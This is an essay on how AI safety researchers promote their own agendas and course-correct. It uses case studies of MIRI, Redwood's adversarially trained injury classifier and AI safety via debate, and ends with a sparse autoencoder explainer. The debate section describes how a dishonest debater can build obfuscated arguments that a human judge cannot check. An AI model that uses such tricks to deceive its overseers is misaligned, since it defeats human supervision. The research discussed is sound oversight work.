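# When safety researchers advocate for their own research agenda

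## What it means to advocate for your own research agenda

A research agenda is a set of linked projects based on one claim about how to solve a problem. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes AI safety as the field that seeks to prevent or reduce the harms AI systems cause. One agenda within it is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Its projects vary widely, but most are based on the claim that understanding what happens inside a model helps people judge whether it is safe.

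The originator of an agenda is the person or group that started it and that the public associates with it. Originators usually also advocate for their agenda, which means arguing in public that other people should fund it, join it or rely on it. If they persuade enough people, it becomes the field's flagship approach, the one with the largest share of the field's money, recruits or public attention.

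An agenda underdelivers when its results fall well short of what its advocates said to expect. This can happen even if the agenda produces useful work. Its central idea can even be correct, but the work takes thirty years when advocates said ten. A field course-corrects when its researchers change what they work on or what they claim because results disappointed or conditions changed.

The researchers who start an agenda usually know its weak points better than anyone, and they have the most to lose by describing them. Some describe them anyway. In 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, announced that its main research push had largely failed. When researchers sound confident about an agenda they started, outsiders have to work out how much of that confidence comes from knowing the work and how much from needing it to succeed.

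### Why originators promote their work

*What Should We Do in Science?* points out that a new line of research cannot have much success to show before anyone has developed it. Developing it takes money and staff, so somebody has to argue for it on its promise alone. At that stage, the originators may be the only people who understand the idea well enough to make the case. They also have to persuade younger researchers to risk several years of their careers on it.

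Researchers who advocate for their own agenda have a reason to overstate its promise. Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, argues in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (2019) that over-optimistic advocacy often leads to exaggerated performance claims and underestimates of cost and schedule. He names the space shuttle and the Hubble telescope as extreme cases, and suggests that the success of the Apollo moon landings made people more tolerant of unrealistic claims. This is an insider's judgement about large engineering projects, and research agendas may differ. But any competition for funds can create a similar incentive, because a candid proposal looks worse than an inflated one if reviewers can't tell which is which.

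### Merton: scrutiny instead of selflessness

*The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) is the classic account of how science copes with self-interest. In it, the sociologist Robert Merton listed four norms that scientists hold one another to. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism" means treating findings as common property. The other two, disinterestedness and organised scepticism, bear most directly on advocacy.

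Merton's norm of disinterestedness allows scientists to have a stake in their results. He wrote that scientists have all sorts of motives, and that "a distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives" sets their behaviour apart. Because other experts can check the work, even a vain or ambitious researcher has reason to behave as a disinterested one would. Organised scepticism is the habit of suspending judgement and examining beliefs by empirical and logical criteria. On this account, an originator who campaigns for an agenda breaks no norm, so long as qualified people can and do examine the claims.

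Merton inferred these norms from what scientists wrote and what made them indignant, not from measurements of their behavior. He argued that the control works because scientists answer mainly to their peers, whereas doctors and lawyers serve clients who cannot judge their work. He warned that incentives to evade the norms develop when scientists' dealings with laymen become the important ones. An originator who pitches to a donor or briefs a minister is in that position.

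### Mitroff: the moon scientists

A generation later Ian Mitroff, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, studied how committed scientists were to their theories. The Apollo programme offered something close to a natural experiment, because scientists had published rival theories of the moon's origin and astronauts were about to bring back rocks. Mitroff reports in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* that he interviewed each of more than 40 Apollo scientists four times over three years, in the gaps between missions from Apollo 11 to Apollo 16. He asked them, among other things, which colleagues were most attached to their pet hypotheses and least likely to give them up because of the new data.

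The same three names came up repeatedly, and the group also picked these three most often as outstanding examples of the bold, speculative theorist. The scientists rated them on ten scales, such as biased to impartial and creative to unimaginative, and judged them exceptionally creative but also biased and aggressive. Over the three years, their peers saw almost no change in their positions on the hypotheses they had long been associated with.

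That last finding is weaker than it looks, partly because it covers only three theorists. The people who judged that the three had not changed their positions had also already named them as stubborn, so reputation alone could have produced some of the agreement.

The interviews are better evidence of what the scientists thought about commitment in general. Nearly all of them laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer of nature, and many said that scientists ought to be partisan. "Bias has a role to play in science and it serves it well," one told Mitroff, arguing that each side of a dispute needs somebody to defend it. Another said that without commitment nobody would have the energy to fight the physical and bureaucratic obstacles to collecting data on the moon. Some admitted that commitment affected what they said in public. "The statements you make in public are actually stronger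 than you believe in," said one, who thought that nobody listens to neutral statements. Mitroff granted that many of these reasons might be rationalisations, but thought them worth recording as the working rules of practising scientists.

Mitroff drew up a list of counter-norms in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974). The university course notes *Scientific norms and counter-norms* (2023) reproduce the list. He set "interestedness" against disinterestedness, meaning that close colleagues expect a scientist to serve their own circle. He set "organised dogmatism" against organised scepticism, meaning that scientists should believe their own findings with utter conviction and doubt everyone else's. He thought science contains both sets of norms at once, and that the conflict between them is normal.

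If scientists do not test their own theories hard, somebody else must. Mitroff's answer was that scientists test theories by pitting them against each other's. That requires opponents with the resources to respond, and a flagship approach that takes most of a field's money may leave few of them. One of the scientists also cautioned that lunar physics was not typical. He said theorists dominated it because nobody had been able to do experiments on the moon until two years earlier.

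### Lakatos: how long may one persist?

So far commitment looks tolerable, even useful, up to some point, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say where that point lies. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he examined whole research programmes rather than single hypotheses. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its scientists refuse to give up, a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when observations contradict predictions, and a set of techniques for solving problems. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newtonians kept the law of gravitation and checked their assumptions about atmospheric refraction, or proposed another planet that nobody had yet seen.

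Lakatos had no objection to this. He said that every programme has unexplained anomalies from start to finish, so contrary evidence alone cannot separate good programmes from bad. He judged a programme by what its adjustments led to. In a progressive programme, theory leads scientists to facts that nobody expected. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and 72 years later it did. In a degenerating programme, scientists revise the theory only to accommodate what they already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that a prediction counts as novel only if neither a rival programme nor conventional wisdom had already supplied it.

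Lakatos's test has no deadline. He asked for leniency towards young programmes, which may need decades, and he allowed that a degenerating one can recover. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend objected that people cannot use a standard without a time limit to decide what to do. In a longer essay on the history of science, Lakatos replied that they had confused judging a programme with advising its members. He thought scientists could rationally stay with a programme even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they did not deceive themselves about the risk. "What one must not do," he wrote, "is to deny its poor public record." But he also thought that journal editors should reject a degenerating programme's papers and that foundations should refuse to fund it, though he conceded that such decisions take common sense and will be disputed.

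Many AI safety agendas aim more to produce a working method than to predict something about nature, so the test has to be adapted. The nearest equivalent of a novel fact is a result that advocates specified beforehand and that a baseline method, one that is simpler or takes fewer resources, does not also achieve.

### Laudan: worth working on, or worth believing?

In a 1977 book, Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, distinguished two decisions that arguments about agendas tend to treat as one (described in Fischer 2025, *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*). In the context of acceptance, scientists choose which theory to treat as if it were true, such as when they decide whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer. In the context of pursuit, they choose what to work on.

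Laudan argued that scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, but pursue the one that is solving them fastest. For example, an old approach may have solved forty problems and now add one a year, while a new one has solved three, all in the past year. If the problems matter equally, a scientist following Laudan's rules would rely on the old approach and work on the new one, without contradiction.

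Later philosophers have treated the choice of what to pursue as a question of costs and benefits. They multiply what a project could teach by its chance of success, then compare the result with the project's cost and with the same calculation for its competitors. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, add that this comparison rarely uses actual numbers. They also note that people deciding what to pursue may rely on analogies and rules of thumb that would be far too weak to justify belief, and that several rival ideas can deserve pursuit at the same time. An argument that an agenda is promising therefore doesn't justify giving it most of a field's resources.

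Advocacy asks people to fund an agenda, join it or rely on it. Funding or joining an agenda is a way of pursuing it, while relying on it means accepting that it works. For example, a company that releases a model because a new monitoring technique found nothing wrong has accepted that the technique works. A researcher can honestly say that their method is the best bet available, and a listener can conclude that it works. Much of the damage that promotion does to credibility probably starts with this misunderstanding, even though no one has said anything false.

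### The setting of AI safety research

Four features of AI safety make these problems sharper than they are in, say, chemistry.

AI safety funding comes from few places. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list on the field's web forums, puts 2025 giving at $400 million for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and $60 million for Longview Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund directed roughly $29 million to AI that year, about 86% of its $34 million total, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The bulletin warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that it counts some money twice, but the gap between Coefficient Giving and Longview is too wide for that to matter much. For 2026 the bulletin expected $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. A researcher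 promoting their own agenda may have to convince only a handful of grantmakers, and may have no other funders to turn to after disappointing them.

Many of the researchers also work for the companies whose products they are trying to make safe. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post that traces research directions through dated events, found technical work concentrating around a few players, with the AI company Anthropic the most connected. Researchers inside a company have the advantage of studying models that outsiders cannot fully inspect, but their employer sells those models, so good news about a safety method can help sales. Independent groups also have some ties to the industry. The research nonprofit FAR.AI lists among its principal supporters Coefficient Giving and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in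 Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues identify four channels through which AI safety's ideas develop and spread: community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Much of the argument, including the funder bulletin and the genealogy, appears on the forums without formal review. Readers there can object publicly within hours, which few journals allow, but nobody has to answer them, and many of those readers belong to the same community as the author. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's problems by building an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

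Finally, many people in the field expect dangerous AI within years. Lakatos could wait decades for a research programme to succeed, but someone who expects a catastrophe within five years cannot, and may conclude that the field should put all its effort into its best idea now. The same belief is a reason to drop a failing idea quickly, so having little time makes both overselling and slow correction more harmful.

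### Four questions for any case

Agendas in different fields fail in different ways, and their defenders explain the failures differently. Four questions make the cases easier to compare.

1. What did advocates promise? The answer should come from documents of the time, such as proposals, launch announcements and talks, because people revise their memories of what they expected. It matters whether they said that the agenda was worth trying or that others could depend on it.

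2. What result would have counted against it? The best answer is one that the originators gave in advance. Lakatos doubted that Newton's followers could have given one, so silence on this point is forgivable in a young programme. It is harder to forgive once people rely on the work.

3. Who reported the shortfall? When originators make a statement that weakens the case for their own agenda, it is an admission against interest, and it carries weight for that reason. A rival who reports the same thing may be right, but has an agenda to promote too. Sometimes nobody reports it at all.

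4. What happened to the money and people? An originator can admit failure while the budget stays as it was, and a team can move to other work without a word. Names are a poor guide here. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, research directions usually get absorbed or slip into the background, and few simply die. Reward modelling, which trains a system to predict what people would approve of, had its last separate event in 2017 but continued to 2025 as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way to train chatbots.

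## AI safety agendas whose backers changed course

Between November 2018 and December 2020, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its case for a new research programme, a progress report to donors, and a statement that the programme had largely failed. Readers can therefore compare what its leaders hoped for with what they later admitted. Redwood Research, a younger nonprofit, left a similar record, as did the researchers who proposed AI safety via debate.

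### MIRI's new research directions

MIRI works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In 2014 it published its first technical agenda, Agent Foundations, which was mathematical work on how to describe a reasoner that is smaller than the world around it and has to reason about itself. MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting to explore new directions while continuing with Agent Foundations. When MIRI later admitted failure, it was referring only to the new directions.

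In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the institute's new research directions. Developers train today's neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a huge collection of numbers in whichever direction reduces the error. Nobody designs the resulting network, so people find it hard to understand. Soares wanted a different foundation for AI that would be transparent from the start. MIRI's researchers also hoped to learn which parts of thinking a program could carry out in a way people can follow, and to work on some of the deeper alignment problems in software.

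Soares promised a kind of understanding he called "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He wrote that at twenty he was not confused about infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been, because later mathematicians had worked out the concepts and passed them on. He thought that people were still confused about words such as "optimisation", and would have to resolve that confusion before they could safely aim a very powerful system at a goal.

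Soares wrote that none of the staff expected the work to fail soon, and that some hoped it might eventually lead to a way to attack every basic alignment problem on their list. But he also called it blue-sky research and guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in it. He conceded that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract argument, with weak support from demonstrations. In Laudan's terms, this was a case for pursuit, because Soares was asking engineers to join the work but not asking anyone to rely on it.

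It is harder to say what would have counted against the programme. Soares wrote that MIRI's staff had models of which short-term feats would indicate progress, but he did not list the feats. Outsiders could not easily devise their own test, because MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them.

Soares gave several reasons for MIRI's secrecy. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and he doubted that many people would benefit. He also worried that an insight about alignment might help somebody build more powerful AI. He could not tell whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic, a way of computing that keeps track of rounding errors, does nothing to speed up ordinary computation, so its inventor could publish it without any such worry. Probability theory can't sort photographs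 of cats by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered the methods that can. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely when they knew that nobody would share the conversation.

He also listed the drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, would get less feedback from outside scientists, and would have more trouble raising money, since donors could not easily tell whether the work was worth supporting. He hoped to offset some of the recruiting problem but expected MIRI to bear most of the other drawbacks in full.

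The loss of feedback matters most because, in Merton's account, scrutiny by peers keeps researchers' self-interest in check. A donor to MIRI in 2019 had to judge it by its leaders' reputation and their own account of its progress.

In its December 2019 fundraiser, MIRI (2019) said it remained "excited" about its directions and asked for $1 million. It had added eight research staff in two years, with a ninth about to start, and expected to add around ten more by the end of 2021. It projected a 2020 budget of $6.8 million, up from around $6 million. In the same appeal, Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected and that he was disappointed by how much time he had spent shoring up his own frameworks, but he still expected exciting results "reasonably soon".

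His evidence was that he felt less confused each week than the week before. As an example, he described the moment when researchers notice that three apparently unrelated problems all call for order theory, a branch of mathematics. Such moments may well accompany real progress, but a team can also have them without making any, and readers of the appeal had no way to tell which was happening.

A year later MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Its slow pace was part of the reason they lost hope. Soares thought the whole field had to finish its work before the arrival of AI that can do most of what people can, and that researchers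 should abandon a project moving too slowly to meet that deadline. He gave this one about four years, whereas Lakatos might have allowed decades.

MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter and said it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid. It could afford to wait because it had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and about $2 million from others. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and some moved on to different experiments. The budget changed much less than the research. MIRI expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, compared with slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020.

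MIRI continued its other research. In 2020 its researchers published Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider. When a forum reader took the December statement to mean that MIRI was giving up on its approach to agent foundations, a MIRI employee replied that it was scaling back only the directions begun in 2017.

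The people with most to lose deserve credit for reporting this failure themselves, and plainly, a year after telling donors they were excited about the research. But they had published so little of it that nobody else could work out which of Soares's three explanations was right, and another group could repeat the mistake without knowing it. The admission may also have harmed MIRI less than it seems, because it fitted MIRI's wider message that alignment is very hard. Its leaders said that losing hope in their own project had not made them any less pessimistic about other people's.

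MIRI has since made spreading that wider message its main work. In early 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and politicians and the public had responded to their warnings better than they expected. They said that the field, including MIRI, had made little technical progress compared with what was needed. One staff member recorded a dissent, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the longer run.

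MIRI had reversed itself before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that he had been completely wrong about this, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. This history could count both for and against trusting MIRI. Its leaders say so when they change their minds, which is rare and useful, but they have also been confident about several things that they later gave up.

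### Redwood's injury classifier

Outsiders could argue about Redwood's project in much more detail, because Redwood published its methods and results. In 2021 Redwood Research announced that it would modify a language model that writes fan fiction so that the model never continued a story with somebody getting hurt. The researchers expected that people would one day need to ensure that a powerful AI never does some particular terrible thing, and they wanted to practise on a harmless problem.

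Unlike MIRI, Redwood named a test that its project could fail. The first goal was a filter so reliable that nobody could find a story opening for which it had a noticeable chance of letting an injury through. Once the team knew of no remaining failures, it planned to offer a bounty to anyone who found one. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the announcement, was unsure how literally to take the goal of "never" failing. He suggested aiming for a level of reliability that would require the team to do something new.

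*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which one language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system kept drawing sentences until the classifier accepted one. The team then used adversarial training, in which people look for injuries that the classifier misses and the researchers retrain it on those examples. Contractors wrote about 1,500 such examples by hand, and a language model paraphrased these into another 12,500. Contractors then made about 4,900 more with a tool that suggested which words to swap to lower the classifier's estimate.

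Without a filter, about 2.4% of the sentences contained an injury. Filtering with the baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, cut this to about 0.003%, an estimate that rests on two failures. This was possible because the team could set the classifier to reject a third of all proposed sentences without making the stories noticeably worse. After adversarial training the estimate was 0.002%, with error bars too wide to show a difference. Adversarial training did increase the time a contractor with the tool needed to fool the classifier, from 13 minutes to 26.

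Redwood's first blog post about the results was upbeat. The team wrote that adversarial training had improved robustness to all three kinds of attack. It described the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. A reader asked in the comments whether the project had worked, given that the attackers' job had only become twice as hard. A team member replied that they had made some real progress but had hoped for more.

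After further tests, Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, wrote that the team had fallen well short of its target in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which he posted under his forum name in September (dmz, 2022). The researchers had held back some of the tool-assisted examples to see what the classifier had learned. With the cut-off at 50%, it judged more than 99% of them harmless, although human labellers had found injuries in most examples of this kind. One of the team also spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1%.

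An informal experiment had suggested that the tool made attackers ten times faster, but in a direct comparison it made them about twice as fast at finding mild failures. The team guessed that it helped more with flagrant ones.

In the same post, the team said that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive and that it regretted "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished". It also added a notice to the top of the original post.

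The team did not give up on adversarial training. It argued that its results didn't show that the method fails, because the team had made too many mistakes in applying it. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as they could, so they wrote about borderline injuries, and the classifier never trained on flagrant ones. The team had also updated the model only once while contractors were using the final version of the tool, which let them repeat the same few tricks. It suspected, too, that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the attackers' style.

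All of this is plausible, but Lakatos would also have expected it from people protecting a central idea. The way to find out whether it is true is to fix the mistakes and try again. Redwood moved to simpler tasks, made less progress than it wanted over several months, and stopped. An academic who advised the team said afterwards that one or two months should have been enough to decide to stop.

The project succeeded by academic standards. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper by Ziegler and colleagues for its main track in 2022. Its reviewers judged whether the paper was a worthwhile contribution, but Redwood had set itself a much harder goal. If the team had said nothing more, the public record would consist of an encouraging blog post and an accepted paper.

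In the spring of 2023 a group of outside critics published an assessment of Redwood. They counted just over $21 million in grants, about two-thirds of it for Redwood's own operations and nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy. They thought the research was underwhelming for the money. The classifier's failure did not surprise them, because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make models robust to attack, with little success. They thought Redwood could have saved time by reading more and getting more advice from specialists. They also described personal and board ties between Redwood and its main funder, and doubted that the funder could judge it impartially. But they commended Redwood for its willingness to drop an approach that wasn't working.

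Redwood's chief executive replied that the team had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before it started. He accepted that the team had made important mistakes on the project. He thought the organisation's biggest error was growing too fast, which people at its funder had warned him about more than once.

The academic adviser objected to the critics' reasoning, arguing that any ambitious project that fails will look doomed in hindsight and that people had advised him against many of his most successful projects. The critics answered that they did not object to the choice of problem, but thought the team had needed a new idea before working on it. Everyone involved seems to have agreed that Redwood should have noticed sooner that it was failing, which is a smaller complaint than the one the critics appeared to start with.

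### AI safety via debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that systems trained this way would learn to argue honestly.

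The hope for debate had a mathematical basis. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* that a judge with limited computing time can use a debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. One example is working out who wins certain long games if both sides play perfectly. This works because a debate follows only one line of argument. When a debater makes a false claim, the opponent objects, the debater breaks the claim into smaller ones, the opponent objects to one of those, and so on until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check.

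The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the lie. Nobody expected that of real systems, but the researchers hoped that a trained model would represent a problem well enough to find the weak point in an argument without searching all of it.

Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano tried the idea with people in both roles, arguing about physics problems such as what happens to a floating iceberg or a train on a circular track. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could use a vague word early on and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. Under the new rules, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved from earlier in the debate, which had no access to what was said afterward.

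After the changes, a dishonest debater could still build a long argument that contained a mistake, and neither side would know where it was.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a search for the factors of a number, and a small number makes it easier to follow. Suppose that the question is whether 8,051 is prime. It isn't, because it equals 83 × 97. If a number that size has any factors apart from 1 and itself, at least one of them must be 89 or less. So a dishonest debater can argue:

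1. 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 45.
2. 8,051 has no factor from 46 to 89.
3. Therefore 8,051 is prime.

The second claim is false. If the honest debater objects to it, the dishonest one splits it again, into 46 to 67 and 68 to 89, and again exactly one half is false. Here the honest debater can find 83 by trial and error, and so will object to the false half every time.

If the debate is about RSA-2048 instead of 8,051, the number is 617 digits long and too big for either debater to factor. The honest debater can still show that it isn't prime, because some tests detect this without finding a factor. So the honest debater knows that the claim about one of the two halves must be false, but not which one. The dishonest debater can choose the dividing points so that the factor is about equally likely to be on either side. An honest debater who guesses has a (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or about one in a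 thousand, of picking the correct half in all of the first ten rounds. Otherwise the debate ends on a true claim, and the judge sees nothing wrong with the dishonest argument.

The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest side's case. That case includes a proof that the test works, and the dishonest debater can claim that the proof contains a mistake without saying where. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error but can't point to it. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument will hold, and a step checked in the dishonest one almost certainly will too.

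Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics debates worried them more, because they found they could build misleading arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, a debater picks a relevant claim that is about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong, assumes it, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

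Barnes and Christiano concluded that the earlier hope had been "overly optimistic". If the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that someone could check with about that much power. Both sides might then as well write out their arguments in full and have a program check them for mistakes, and debate loses much of its advantage. The experiments used human debaters, so they do not show how often trained models would find or exploit the trick. But Barnes and Christiano thought it might be a significant obstacle with models too, since experts often know things they cannot justify to a layperson step by step.

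Christiano was reporting a flaw in his own proposal, and Irving gave feedback on the write-up. According to Barnes and Christiano, Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier. The new finding was how easily people could exploit it in ordinary language. It probably helped that the original claim, unlike "deconfusion", was exact enough for sceptics to know which assumption to test. The proof depended on debaters having unlimited computing power.

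Work on debate continued, and in 2025 Irving and two colleagues proposed a version called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks one of these estimates and labels it too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. The estimator no longer has to locate the mistake. If one of a thousand intervals contains a factor, for example, the estimator can give each "no factor here" claim a probability of 99.9%, which is consistent with one of the thousand claims being false.

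This requires an extra assumption. To win, the honest side needs an argument whose conclusion would hold under small changes in these probabilities, and a long proof that fails if any one step is wrong may not qualify. Irving and his colleagues used the phrase "avoiding" obfuscation in their title, but in their summary they claimed to mitigate it under certain stability assumptions. A reader who saw only the title would think they had solved the problem.

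### Safeguarded AI and the power-seeking theorems

Funders can change course too. In November 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) stopped an £18 million machine-learning track within Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA said it believed in the programme's vision as strongly as before. The programme also got a new director and a second thesis, the document that sets out its plan.

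ARIA stopped a large track of work but kept its central idea. In Lakatos's terms, it gave up part of the protective belt and kept the hard core. Stopping a track of that size is a real correction, however ARIA described it. But it provides little evidence about whether the central idea is sound, and ARIA did not present it as a failure of that idea.

Alex Turner, the lead author of a set of theorems about power-seeking, stood by the results but withdrew support for what people were using them to argue. The theorems show that in certain simplified environments, for most of the goals an agent could have, the best possible strategy tends to keep options open, for instance by avoiding being switched off. Many people took this as evidence that trained AI systems would seek power. Turner later warned against that reading. The proofs are still correct, but they apply to perfectly optimal strategies,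 which training a neural network does not generally produce.

### How the cases compare

The table covers the three cases with the fullest records.

| | MIRI's 2017 directions | Redwood's injury classifier | AI safety via debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did advocates promise? | Less confusion about alignment, and perhaps a way into all of its basic problems | A story filter that never lets an injury through | Honest answers win, even when the full argument is too long for a person to check |
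| What would have counted against it? | MIRI did not name a result | Somebody finding a story opening that beats the filter | A dishonest debater beating an honest one |
| Who reported the shortfall? | The programme's leaders | The project team, after a reader had questioned the results | One of the proposal's authors, with a colleague |
| Could outsiders check? | Hardly at all | Yes, from the paper and the follow-up tests | Yes, from worked examples |
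| What happened next? | Staff left or changed projects while the budget stayed similar; MIRI later turned to policy | Several months on simpler tasks, then a stop | Irving and colleagues designed a new protocol |

### Agendas that fade without a statement

In each of these cases, somebody wrote down that the work had fallen short. An agenda that people quietly stop mentioning leaves no such document, so it can't appear in a comparison like this one. The table therefore doesn't show that AI safety researchers usually admit when their work falls short.

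In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt look back on several years of work, including a period of pure theory on a more advanced form of adversarial training that "didn't go anywhere". They also mention that Redwood never published most of Greenblatt's early interpretability research. The recording is nearly four hours long and was made years after the events. Redwood is more open about its failures than it had to be, but a researcher who relied on its papers would still have missed these.

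The organisations that publish admissions may also have less to lose than others. MIRI had most of a year's budget in new donations when it announced its failure. Redwood's main funder already knew its plans and had staff working in the same building, so a candid blog post was unlikely to surprise it. A group with three months of money left, or a doctoral student whose thesis depends on the agenda, would be taking a much bigger risk. If admissions come mainly from those who risk little by making them, these organisations' survival doesn't show that admitting failure is safe.

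A fairer sample would include every AI safety agenda launched in a given year, even those that nobody has mentioned since. Somebody could list what each agenda's backers originally promised and then find out what became of it.

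## Interpretability: from full reverse-engineering to practical tools

Mechanistic interpretability has a fuller record than the other agendas because several teams worked on it at once and publicly tested one another's methods. Anthropic made it central to the company's direction from the start, and Google DeepMind, universities and start-ups also built teams. By December 2026, the DeepMind and Anthropic teams had moved away from trying to explain fully how a neural network works. Meanwhile, one of the field's early researchers was arguing that a full explanation was much closer than he had feared.

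### The aim and the obstacle

In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into source code that a programmer can read. They hoped this would let people explain a model's bad behaviour and perhaps foresee problems in models not yet built.

The obvious place to start is the neuron, a unit that combines numbers from earlier units and passes on a single number, its activation. Chris Olah, who started this line of research at Google and continued it at OpenAI, found neurons in image models that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels. He and his colleagues could also see how the network connected them, so that wheels in the lower part of a picture made the car neuron respond more strongly. But many neurons were hard to interpret because they responded to unrelated things. The most famous one responded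 both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. This can work because most concepts are absent most of the time.

Two neurons are enough to show how it could work. Plot one neuron's activation across the page and the other's up the page, and give three concepts arrows of length 1 that point 120° apart:

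- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−½, √3/2)
- C = (−½, −√3/2)

You can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each activation by that concept's matching coordinate and adding the results. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are both −½. The network can discard negative readings, so it recovers A exactly. If A and B are present together, the activations are (½, √3/2) and the three readings are ½, ½ and −1, so A and B are still identified correctly, but at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the information is lost.

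Somebody who studied only the first neuron would see it react to all three concepts and could not tell what it was for. In 2022 Anthropic researchers trained very small networks that packed concepts together like this, which showed that the effect is possible. Whether it is common in large networks is a separate question, which came up again in 2026.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to undo the packing. It takes the list of activations *x* from one place in the model and rewrites it as a longer list of features, most of which should be zero for any given input. It then tries to rebuild the original list from those features:

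f(x) = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here *W*, *b* and *c* are numbers that the SAE learns, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature *i*, and dᵢ is the direction that the feature stands for. In the standard version, each direction has length 1 and training makes this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + … + |fₘ(x)|)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, which measures how much the rebuilt list differs from the original. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each feature the SAE uses. Researchers set the penalty's weight, λ. If λ is zero, the SAE can copy the activations with a jumble of meaningless features. If λ is too high, the SAE leaves out information in order to use fewer features.

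An SAE learns its features without labels. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model do this.

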